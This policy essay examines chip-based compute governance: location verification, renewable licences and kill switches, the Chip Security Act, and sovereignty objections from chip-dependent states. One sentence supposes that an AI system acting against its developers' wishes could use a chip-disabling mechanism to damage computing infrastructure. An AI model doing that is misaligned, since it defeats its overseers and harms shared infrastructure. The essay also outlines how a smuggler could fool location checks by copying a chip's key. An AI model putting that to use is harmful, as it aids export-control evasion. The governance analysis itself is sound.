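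Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Such an exemption would require the public to trust the companies to limit themselves only for the sake of safety. A statute would require less trust and would also bind developers that refused to join. Amodei himself wrote in his September essay, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, that regulation covering all American frontier companies would be the most effective method. In his November follow-up, he proposes principles for such a law, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

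A legal limit could bind ten developers as effectively as five, though enforcing it would take more inspectors. Having few developers helps most with a voluntary pause, the arrangement competition law is most likely to forbid.

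## Controls built into chips and the civil-liberties objections

A legal limit on AI development needs inspectors to enforce it, and some researchers propose automating part of their work with on-chip mechanisms. These are functions in a chip's hardware or firmware that report on the chip or limit its use. Nvidia's chips provide just over 60% of the world's AI computing power, so a function that Nvidia added to its designs would eventually reach most of the industry. Whoever controlled that function would have some power over most of the industry, so someone who accepts inspections of data centres might still object to it.

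### Six mechanisms, from weakest to strongest

| Mechanism | What it lets its holder do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Confirm that a message came from a particular chip | In commercial use |
| Location verification | Confirm that the chip is within a certain distance of a known point | Demonstrated on H100s; Nvidia sells a version |
| Workload log | Find out what the chip has been computing | Proposal |
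| Limits on links | Keep chips from forming large clusters | Proposal |
| Renewable licence | Let the chip run only while permission lasts | Proposal |
| Remote disabling | Stop the chip at will | Proposal; Nvidia says its chips have no such function |

Modern AI chips routinely prove their identity by signing messages with a secret cryptographic key stored in each chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check which chip a message came from. Cloud companies already use these signatures to confirm that nobody has tampered with a customer's work, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of a chip-tracking bill published by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

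A workload log records what a chip does as well as which chip it is. In one design, Shavit's firmware would record fingerprints of a model's weights. In another, from the Center for a New American Security, users would report data about their processing to the manufacturer, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

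The other three mechanisms restrict the chip. The research organisation RAND has proposed "fixed sets", which would limit which chips can communicate with each other. In Sastry and colleagues' version, chips would exchange data at full speed inside an approved group and only slowly with chips outside it. If each group had 1,000 H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one group about eight years, but owners could still train smaller models or serve users. American export officials have asked the public for such technical ideas. Researchers still have to work out what speed limit would block large training runs without disrupting other work.

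RAND has also proposed a licence that covers a set amount of processing, after which the chip needs a new one. If each licence covered 10²¹ operations, an H100 at 40% utilisation would use it up in about 29 days, so a smuggled chip in constant use would stop within a month of its last renewal. In Sastry and colleagues' version, a regulator would renew the licence, the chip's manufacturer would administer the system, and an expired licence would stop the chip or slow it down.

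A command to disable a chip could take effect at once, but a smuggler could block it by disconnecting the chip from the network. Disconnecting the chip would not defeat a licence, because the chip eventually stops working if its licence is not renewed. Remote disabling therefore gives whoever controls it more power over an ordinary customer whose chips are online, while a licence may work better against smugglers.

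### How location verification works

The best-developed method uses "landmark" servers, whose positions are known. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how it works, and in outline a check has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a message containing a new random number, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
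3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the answer took.
4. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way:

200 km per millisecond × 5 milliseconds = 1,000 km

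The chip is therefore within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay. Someone trying to cheat could replace the fibre with a faster radio link, but the chip would still have to be within 1,500 km.

Suppose the server is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a smuggler has taken the chip to Shenzhen, where street vendors have openly sold H100s. The two places are about 2,600 km apart, so a signal would take at least 26 milliseconds to travel there and back by fibre, or 17 by radio. An answer within 10 milliseconds would rule out Shenzhen. An accomplice in Malaysia who passed the message on to China would add to the delay. To fool the server, the smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip and leave a copy near Johor.

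A slow answer narrows down a chip's location much less. A chip in Johor might take 30 milliseconds to answer on a congested network, but a chip in Shenzhen could take that long too. The method is also harder to use near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would need an answer in little more than a millisecond to rule out a move across the border.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. That precision would require a signal round trip of about 0.8 milliseconds, and therefore a server close to each data centre. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy calls such methods complex and often unreliable for precise locations. That is a fair criticism of the 50-mile figure, but it matters less for a chip in Malaysia, because officials only need to know that it is not in China.

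The system should be cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that it would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Its researchers thought the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. A demonstration on H100s relied on servers from Google's cloud, so existing machines may be good enough.

A successful location check shows which chip responded and roughly where it is, but not who is using it or what they are computing. As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out, a chip in Singapore could be part of Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud, or a Chinese shell company could be training a model on it. Location verification would therefore not detect the rented computing that the American remote-access rule is meant to restrict. A chip that stops responding may have gone to China, but it may also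 have broken down, or its owner may have disconnected it from the internet for security, so someone still has to check in person.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers want location checks mainly to catch smugglers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, reached China illegally in 2024. According to Transformer, a shell company in a third country typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. A single shipment can contain 10,000 GPUs.

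Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text, in the Office of Representative Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every chip the bill covered. A later version is more flexible. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed in June that Commerce should have a year to require some reliable way of checking whether exported chips have gone illegally to a country under an American arms embargo, or to any other country Commerce names. The text accepts several methods:

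- inspections or stocktaking at the approved site;
- regular statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it controls the chips and can account for all of them;
- location checks by signal delay, in software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce finds convincing.

The duty would apply only to exported chips designed or marketed for data centres. Commerce could waive it if the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and met two further conditions, but would have to give Congress its reasons and 30 days' notice. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the duty would cost the government $12 million up to 2031, mostly to pay for ten more officials.

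The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Act in March 2026. By November the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill included the Act, although the White House had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that the version congressional leaders accepted for the final package in December would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Its exact wording may differ from the June text.

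The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review. In 2025 the association and other trade groups had asked for a full feasibility study before any legislation. The industry is right that nobody has tried location checks on millions of chips, and a demonstration on a few H100s can't show how many false alarms a worldwide system would produce. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that companies cannot refuse to deploy a technology and then cite the lack of deployment as proof that it won't work.

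The objection is weaker against the June text, which lets exporters use inspections instead. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the Act, also says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this. According to Infobae, a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that checks by signal were the cheapest of the permitted methods.

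Industry executives also raised a commercial objection, telling the Hindustan Times that compulsory tracking would discourage export deals and help Chinese competitors (*Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*).

### Nvidia's tracker and Foster's licence

Nvidia's own product makes it harder to argue that tracking is unworkable. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor the condition and inventory of their chips. TRT World reported at the time that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software was due to work first on Blackwell chips, and Nvidia was exploring support for older ones.

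On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign AI cloud companies to use software called Fleet Intelligence. According to CBS News, the Commerce Department will be able to audit which chips these companies have and where, and Nvidia will also check sites after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each were equal to 2.5 H100s, 100,000 of them would be less than 2% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025.

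Letting Nvidia run the landmark servers also creates a conflict of interest, because the company earns money from a chip wherever it ends up. Commerce Department audits reduce that problem, and putting the servers under independent control would reduce it further.

Foster wants to go beyond tracking. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and to stop those without a proper export licence from starting up. The Chip Security Act included tracking but would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong place. In November 2026 Foster said that the following year he would propose a stricter law requiring a licence to operate advanced processors. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

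Foster's reasoning relies on chip suppliers being concentrated. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, he says that democracies control all the chokepoints for high-end AI chips and share a responsibility to keep the technology from "basically China, Russia, Iran". If chips came from dozens of countries, buyers who disliked the licence could choose a supplier that didn't require it.

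### Privacy and security

People do so much of their work, talking and reading on computers that a record of what chips compute could expose almost any part of their lives. Sastry and colleagues raise this danger themselves. It is a serious objection to workload logs because a cloud cluster processes the private documents and questions of people who have no dealings with the chips' owner.

Confidential computing might answer the privacy objection to logs if engineers can make it work for AI oversight. Sastry and colleagues compare this kind of technology to the "information barriers" designed for nuclear inspections, which confirm just enough about a warhead to show that a country is keeping an agreement. But they treat it as a research goal, so the objection stands for now.

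A location check does not need to read any of a chip's computations. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that operators already collect more revealing data, such as the power each chip uses. Kimpson's experiments support the claim that such data is revealing, since he could detect forbidden training from a GPU's electrical current alone. But a customer who lets its cloud provider have this data may still object to a government having any of it.

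The same group says that companies would keep location data to themselves unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the June text lets Commerce keep a record of every covered chip, including its location and current user, and demand the information needed to maintain that record. A list of who uses the world's exported AI chips is more sensitive than a set of approximate locations. Most of the listed users would be companies, which limits the threat to individuals, but a company may have good reasons to keep its purchases private from a foreign government.

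Another fear is that criminals and spies could also use a control meant for officials. Nvidia made this case in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025, arguing that a built-in way to disable chips would create a single point of failure in equipment as varied as hospital scanners and air-traffic radar. Its main precedent was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a back door for the government. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the design the next year, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

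Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument. It published the post after the Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, and foreign customers who suspect a hidden switch may buy from someone else. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which has long opposed back doors in encryption, makes the same argument. Sastry and colleagues accept much of it, and warn that attackers, or even an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, could use a disabling mechanism to damage computing infrastructure.

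Location checks are much less open to objection. In its post, Nvidia objected to permanent controls that users cannot control but defended optional software that customers choose to run, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes that distinction in support of the Act. The checks could use keys already in the chips and would not need any command that stops or slows the chips.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy replies that a flaw in the tracking software could reveal the locations of military and government chips, or give attackers a way into the rest of the system. That risk is real, because any program that answers outside messages can have flaws. Still, a kill switch would be more dangerous than a well-isolated location check, because an intruder who took it over could shut down thousands of machines at once, rather than learn where a chip was or fake the check's answers.

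### Permission to run a program

An ordinary computer runs whatever its owner tells it to. Sastry and colleagues describe most computing as "permissionless", and think this is a large part of why digital technology has done so much for economic growth. Under a renewable licence, a chip's buyer would need continuing permission to use it. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake, in case he decides the customer shouldn't be driving.

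A company, as well as a government, might hold that control. Sastry and colleagues mention in a footnote that chip producers could use the same mechanism to enforce their own terms of service automatically. Anti-monopoly writers have good reason to dislike this idea. American investigators have already asked whether Nvidia gave more AI chips to customers as a reward for buying its networking equipment. A licence system could let a dominant supplier pressure customers long after the sale, for example by delaying renewals for those who also bought from a rival.

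Sastry and colleagues describe a scheme in which more than one party, such as a regulator and an independent auditor, must approve a risky training run. They compare it to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person. No official or company could then approve a dangerous run alone, but each party could also veto harmless or valuable work.

Defenders can reply that these mechanisms would apply to data-centre chips, which few individuals own, and that cloud companies can already cut off anyone who rents. They can also argue that a narrow control might replace a broad ban. American export rules now deny advanced chips to many buyers because officials can't tell what those buyers will do with them. If a chip could not join a large cluster, officials might let a foreign university buy it. The licence would then reduce existing owners' freedom but let some people buy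 chips they can't buy today.

This is a good argument if governments actually relax the bans. But the June text only asks Commerce for any recommendations on more flexible export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

The objection that chip controls limit what owners can compute hardly applies to a chip that only reports its location, because it can still run any program. As a condition of buying an exported chip, the owner does have to keep it connected, admit inspectors or find some other way to account for it.

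### Expansion and punishment

The history of the Chip Security Act gives some grounds for fearing that governments will later use a tool built to catch smugglers for other purposes. The Senate's 2025 version required officials to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The June 2026 text requires Commerce to assess possible "enhancements", including methods of preventing tampering and unauthorised use, within two years and then annually for three more. Commerce may then make enhanced mechanisms compulsory, and Foster already plans to add a licence.

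The June text of the Act does not clearly forbid kill switches, although supporters say it does. It says that nothing in the section may be "construed to direct" Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would limit where a chip can work. A lawyer could argue that this wording doesn't stop Commerce from choosing to require them. A flat prohibition would be easy to write and would answer the objection better.

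Safety researchers hope for some expansion in how chip controls are used. A register of exported chips that helps to catch smugglers would also help a regulator find the data centres capable of an undeclared training run. Supporters of compute governance can reasonably want both uses, but they can't then call the fear of expansion fanciful.

This objection applies to location checks as much as to the stronger mechanisms. Once the servers, the list of chips and the requirement to answer location checks exist, a firmware update might be enough to make a chip stop working when it gets no reply. Opponents would probably have a chance to fight this change, since it would need new rules or a new law, but it would cost much less than building a system from nothing.

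The last objection is that automatic enforcement could penalize a chip's owner before they have a chance to explain. Sastry and colleagues see automatic enforcement partly as an advantage, because it makes a penalty more certain and reduces the need for physical force. But a cluster of 30,000 H100s costs about $4 million a day to rent at 2023 prices, so mistakenly stopping it for a week would waste about $28 million before anyone had established whether the owner had broken a rule. Stopping even a few chips could hold up a whole training run.

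A location check can't impose a penalty by itself. If Commerce requires companies to report chips that fail a check, under the June text it must account for a reasonable time for them to verify or repair the mechanism before reporting. People would then decide how to respond. They could still make mistakes, and Commerce could punish an operator in Malaysia severely by refusing its next shipment.

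The operator might find that decision hard to challenge. The export-control law contains an exemption from much of the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies, and the June text extends it to chip security. The due-process objection to a tracking mechanism is therefore mainly about the agency, and lawmakers could answer it by giving operators a right of appeal.

### The safeguards Sastry and colleagues propose

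Besides the exemption for consumer hardware, the yearly reviews and the restriction to the gravest harms, Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments use technology that protects privacy. They also recommend writing limits and procedures into law, including rules on what information officials may request, protection for whistleblowers, public reports and access to the courts.

Huizenga's June text does well on consumer hardware because it covers only data-centre chips. It also requires public consultation and unclassified reports to Congress, and it makes reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks a priority for any enhanced mechanisms. It is weakest on access to the courts. Its reviews are also one-sided, because Commerce must consider each time whether to strengthen the mechanisms, but not whether to remove any that are no longer needed.

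The exemption for consumer hardware protects the most people, but it may not last. Sastry and colleagues warn that developers might one day train large models by linking many gaming GPUs, which was not technically feasible on a massive scale when they wrote. A government would then have to extend its controls to machines in people's homes or accept that it could not control some training runs. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments may then have to rely more on tools other than compute.

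## Sovereignty objections from states that depend on foreign chips and clouds

Courts, public reports and elected lawmakers can restrain a government's power over its own people, but they protect people abroad much less. Under the Chip Security Act, American officials would report on chips in Malaysia to the US Congress, which Malaysians don't elect. A government may therefore agree that somebody should oversee advanced AI and still object to another country doing it.

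The objection concerns compute sovereignty, a state's control over the compute that its economy and public services rely on. Sovereignty traditionally means supreme authority within a territory. But a state has less control over the compute in its territory than over the land, because a foreign company may own the data centre and a foreign government may regulate the chips inside it.

### Territory, ownership and chips

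In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) ask how much AI compute a country has on its territory, and what nationality the data centre owners and chip suppliers are. They took a census of the cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centres, run by nine public cloud providers. Three providers each came from the United States, China and Europe, and together the nine had about 70% of the world market.

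According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of 225 regions had AI chips. The United States had 26 of these regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only South American country with one, and South Africa was the only African country.

| Level | What the census found |
|---|---|
| Data centres on the territory | 33 countries host AI chips; 24 have hardware for training, and nine only for inference |
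| Domestic ownership of those data centres | Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries |
| Control of the chips | Most of the chips come from one American company, Nvidia |

The census counts regions rather than chips, so a small site counts as much as an enormous one. It also leaves out private data centres and small local clouds, which the researchers say may matter in their home markets. Some countries may therefore own more of their compute than the table shows.

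*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, suggests a similar pattern of ownership. American companies operated 48% of the projects, weighted by investment, according to a first estimate from public data.

An operator's nationality matters because states claim legal authority over their own companies as well as their territory. Malaysia can regulate any data centre on its soil, but the United States can also give orders to an American company that runs one there. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* points out that the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

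A foreign government can keep jurisdiction over chips even after a buyer owns them outright. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the United States keeps jurisdiction over a covered chip after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made server. A Malaysian company could own the building, the servers and the chips, and still need American permission to rent them to a large Chinese customer.

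### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that whether trade restrains governments depends on the shape of the network. People have often hoped for this restraint because both sides lose when trade stops. But if most connections run through a few hubs, a state with legal authority over a hub gains power that other members of the network lack.

That power has two forms. A state can gather information from what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison designed so that one guard can watch every cell. It can also cut an adversary off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Farrell and Newman tested the idea on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. To use this power, a state needs both legal authority over the hub and domestic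 institutions that let it use the hub.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage a state gets from its position in a network. A credible threat to cut off access may be enough to provide that advantage, so the state doesn't always have to carry it out.

TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Compute Hierarchy* calls compute "almost a textbook case" of both effects. The description fits cloud computing well. Every customer's job runs on the provider's machines, so the provider has continuous records of use and can end the service at once. A government that can instruct the provider has both powers too. Oracle's cancelled lease to Tencent is an example.

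Unlike a payment message, a chip keeps working after it leaves the hub, and its supplier may lose track of it. A country that lost access to new chips would still have its old ones. But if the world's stock kept doubling every seven months, that country's share would fall to an eighth of its original size in 21 months, even if none of its chips broke. This would be ruinous for a country that wanted to train frontier models but much less serious for a hospital that already had a model that met its needs.

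If chips had a built-in licence that needed renewing, their owner could be cut off much as a cloud customer can. A location check would only let the supplier's government monitor the chips more closely.

### The objection and its premises

The sovereignty objection runs as follows:

1. The power to watch compute and cut it off lies mainly with one government, that of the United States.
2. Countries subject to that power have no vote in its use.
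3. The purposes behind it can change with an election.
4. Dependent countries therefore can't count on the United States to use it for safety, or for any other purpose they accept.

The first premise is right as long as "mainly" is not read as "only". The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea also control chokepoints. But American law applies to many foreign-made chips, and the World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud-computing exports.

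The second premise is true, but a defender of the controls can reply that no country has a right to buy another's products, and that deciding what to export is itself an exercise of sovereignty. That reply is strong for chips still in an American company's warehouse but weaker for chips that a Malaysian company already owns in Malaysia, because there the United States is regulating what happens on another country's territory. Foreign companies can comment on the November 2026 rule until 19 January 2027, but by then it will have been in force for two months.

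The third premise has the most evidence behind it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule exempted eighteen allies from its caps, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), but none of the five countries that now face a special licence requirement was among them. The Trump administration dropped that rule. In February 2026 it considered requiring foreign investment in American data centres, or security guarantees, for exports of 200,000 chips or more, according to Reuters, but withdrew the draft. In November it imposed the licence requirement on the five countries instead.

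An exporter to Singapore thus faced the prospect of a national cap, then no cap, then a possible demand for investment, and finally a licence. Only one of those changes followed an election. The ban on H20 sales to China began and ended within a few months under the same president, so a buyer has to worry about policy changing between elections as well as after them.

### Why privacy safeguards don't answer it

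A state that objects to foreign control wants to make the decisions itself, and may intend to watch its citizens more closely than the United States would. Its objection therefore differs from that of citizens who oppose chip monitoring because they want to limit what any government can learn.

The privacy and sovereignty objections also have different remedies. Confidential computing would protect citizens' privacy but leave the same foreign government in control of the chips. If the United States instead gave a country's government control of every chip there, that would meet the sovereignty objection but might leave citizens with less privacy.

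China's case shows how separate the two objections are. Its law compels Chinese companies to hand data stored abroad over to the state. TRT World reports that in 2025 China's internet regulator nevertheless questioned Nvidia over whether tracking features could give the United States back doors into secure systems, which Nvidia denied.

Nobody has published evidence that Nvidia's chips contain a back door, and security specialists told TRT World that engineers could build location checks without one. Chinese officials still had some reason to worry about what might come later, because the Senate was interested in modifying smuggled chips.

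They may also have had a commercial motive, since doubts about Nvidia help Chinese chipmakers. When President Trump agreed that December to allow H200 sales, analysts were unsure whether the Chinese authorities would let companies buy the chips.

A location check can work on a smuggled chip even if China distrusts it. That distrust may do more damage in countries where Nvidia sells legally, if buyers there start to wonder whether the Chinese regulator is right.

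### The licence for five countries

The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The separate limit on Chinese companies' remote access applies worldwide. BIS, the American export-control agency, says the five countries pose a higher-than-normal risk of chips reaching forbidden users. It has not given detailed reasons for each country, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*, and more countries may follow.

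BIS will judge applications case by case, considering American national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are, and how well the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. Of the four Southeast Asian countries, Singapore and Malaysia have export-control laws, Thailand has not fully put its framework into effect, and Indonesia has no dedicated system, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. Under the same rule, applications for the United Arab Emirates begin with a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

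The licence requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The exporter must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their parents, the destination, and the quantity and performance of the chips.

Suppose a Malaysian operator and an American cloud company each order 5,000 H100s for neighbouring sites in Johor. The American company can take delivery as soon as the supplier has stock, but the Malaysian operator must wait for a licence. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, told CNA to expect "delays of months" for new projects. At the 2023 rental price of $5.60 an hour per chip, 5,000 chips bring in about $672,000 a day, so a three-month delay would postpone roughly $60 million of revenue. Lenders may also withhold funds until the operator knows when the chips will arrive.

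The exclusion therefore favours American cloud companies. HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* calls the result a "two-tier operating environment". Hendrichs expects the burden to fall on Chinese-linked operators, traders, and anyone who wants to own chips, including telecoms companies, research institutes and government AI projects. Customers who rent from an American cloud will notice it less.

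BIS has a reasonable defence. It can already investigate and punish an American company under American law wherever the company operates, so requiring a licence would give it less additional control over an American company than over a foreign one. American clouds also can't simply take over the Chinese business that their local rivals lose, because the remote-access limit has no exception for data centres that American companies run, as WilmerHale notes.

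Still, the exclusion depends on a company's nationality, not its record, so a Singaporean operator with excellent customer checks needs a licence that an American operator with poor checks does not. The reported lease to Tencent would have come from an American company. BIS also says it wants to promote the worldwide use of American technology, so it may not see an advantage for American clouds as a drawback, though that doesn't prove the advantage was its aim.

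A country subject to the rule can still host AI compute but will find it harder to own any. Anti-monopoly writers have a further reason to object, because five American companies already own most of the world's AI compute and the exclusion gives them an easier way to acquire more.

### Singapore and Malaysia respond

Both governments chose to cooperate. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country doesn't enforce other states' export controls but would act against businesses that use Singapore to get round them, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He offered to help American officials carry out checks and said his government already tracks how data centres in Singapore use the chips. This is another sign that a state can guard its sovereignty while monitoring compute closely.

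Wong also disputed the impression from sales figures that Singapore uses a large share of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips are in use there, because most go straight to other countries. Singapore's ministries said they were exploring "trusted access" for local companies.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data-centre operators should comply. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the industry fell almost 20% the day after the announcement, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*.

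Cooperation under that much pressure isn't strong evidence of consent. It also hasn't always been mutual. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed too, and its home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help despite repeated requests.

### Shared control, open inspection and guaranteed access

One reply is to share control over access among several countries. Suppose the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea agreed that three of the four had to approve before any of them cut off a buyer. A single election could no longer change the policy. But all four are suppliers, so Malaysia and Brazil would still have no vote. Adding buyers would meet the objection more fully but slow decisions down. The United States would also have to give up a power that it now uses alone against China, and its recent rules don't suggest that it wants to.

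Dependent states could act without American agreement by sharing some compute of their own. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes a pool just large enough to make dependence "reversible", without building the full supply chain that only the United States and China can afford. The pool would probably still contain American chips. It would keep essential services running during a dispute, but its share of the world's compute would shrink while new chips were unavailable.

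Another reply is to make verification open to inspection by every party. Several states could run the servers that check a chip's location, and each could examine the software. This would partly answer China's question about back doors, although finding a hidden circuit among a chip's billions of transistors is much harder than reading code. Power meters and network monitors avoid part of that problem because they sit outside the chip, where both sides can examine them. Inspection would also have to be mutual, and the United States might not accept Chinese inspectors in data centres in Virginia. Even perfect verification would limit only the panopticon effect, and a supplier could still refuse to sell.

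Guaranteeing access in exchange for compliance addresses the refusal directly, and the AI Diffusion Rule contained a version of this. A company from a country not under an American arms embargo could apply for a "National Validated End User" authorisation to build data centres in specified places, up to a specified size, without further licences. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could get one authorisation for most of the world if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips within that group of countries.

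The November 2026 rule removed these authorisations before companies could rely on them. Because one administration can cancel such a guarantee, it doesn't resolve the objection about changes of administration. A treaty would be harder to abandon, though a future government could still withdraw.

BIS already considers a country's export controls and cooperation when it judges an application. Without a treaty, it could publish the standard and give companies from any country that met it the same exclusion as American companies. Singapore would then know what it had to do and what it would receive. BIS could still revoke the exclusion, but it would have to explain why a country that met the standard had lost it.

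### Buyers who look elsewhere

Dependent countries can also try to depend less on the United States. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps what it depends on at each stage and finds alternative suppliers where it can. Alternative suppliers help if a company raises its prices, but they offer little protection from the American government if the alternatives to Nvidia are other American companies, such as AMD and Google. The "sovereign" services that American companies sell have a similar weakness. According to Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, they increase local control over infrastructure and data but often rearrange a country's dependence instead of ending it.

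The main alternative outside American control is Chinese. Chinese cloud providers have been gaining customers abroad, according to the World Bank, and two academics who spoke to CNA expected the new rule to strengthen China's drive to make its own chips. China can also apply pressure. In May 2025 its commerce ministry warned companies that carrying out American restrictions on Huawei's chips might break Chinese law (Okun and Viterale, *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*). An operator with customers from both countries could be unable to comply with both governments.

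A national AI project has more reason to switch to Chinese chips than an operator that depends on Chinese customers, who come to Malaysia for American chips they can't get at home. The project aims to own its hardware and serves local users, and the rule makes it wait when a nearby American cloud company doesn't have to. Whether it could switch depends on how many competitive chips Chinese manufacturers can spare for export.

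The responses from Singapore and Malaysia suggest that the American position is strong for now. Farrell and Newman, however, raised the potential overuse of such power and the ways targeted states might respond. If overuse led buyers outside China to move a tenth of their computing to Chinese chips, the United States would still have a large advantage over China. But a safety regulator that wanted to know about every large training run would be much worse off, because the 30,000-chip cluster in the earlier example was less than 0.2% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

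## Using existing chokepoints versus centralizing frontier development

American chip controls let the market determine how many frontier developers there are. Some safety researchers want governments to set that number by moving frontier development into one project or very few. Both policies rely on concentrated compute, so people can easily mistake chip controls for a milder form of centralization.

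A government that regulates through existing chokepoints uses the concentration that markets have already produced. It places obligations on the few companies that make AI chips or on the owners of large data centres, and any developer that meets the rules may work at the frontier. Under centralization, governments reduce the number of frontier developers by merging them or by forbidding everyone else to train frontier models.

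Suppose a new company raises enough money for a frontier training run. A regulator using existing chokepoints would notice the company's chips and might demand safety tests, but the company could go ahead if it passed. Under centralization, the company could not do the run even if its plans were safe.

Someone can consistently accept chokepoint regulation and reject centralization, because monitoring compute depends on having large sites and few chip suppliers, not few developers. For example, *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, combines close international monitoring with dozens of companies at the frontier.

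Centralization, however, depends on the chokepoints. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single world laboratory for advanced AI. To prevent anyone else from developing it, member states would make cloud companies block large training runs and would withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that refused to join.

Critics can still fear that using existing chokepoints will lead to centralizing frontier development. A register that governments built to find undeclared training runs would make a monopoly easier to enforce later. A licensing agency could also centralize development without announcing it, by setting conditions that only one company could meet. A law requiring the agency to approve every developer that met a published standard would make it harder for the agency to do this.

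### Who decides, who can leave and who stays out

The mildest of the main designs is a joint international laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Its members would share the cost of a cluster that few of them could afford alone. According to Sastry and colleagues, the laboratory could lend compute to any large research project, train frontier models, work on public goods such as clean energy, or study how to control AI. Members could begin with small contributions and increase them as others increased theirs. A member worried about safety could withhold its money until the project dealt with the problem.

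Such a laboratory centralizes development only if its members also close or restrict the alternatives. Otherwise it adds one more frontier developer. Rivals have cooperated on such projects before, but not always permanently. Russia, for example, was an observer at CERN from 1991 until 2022.

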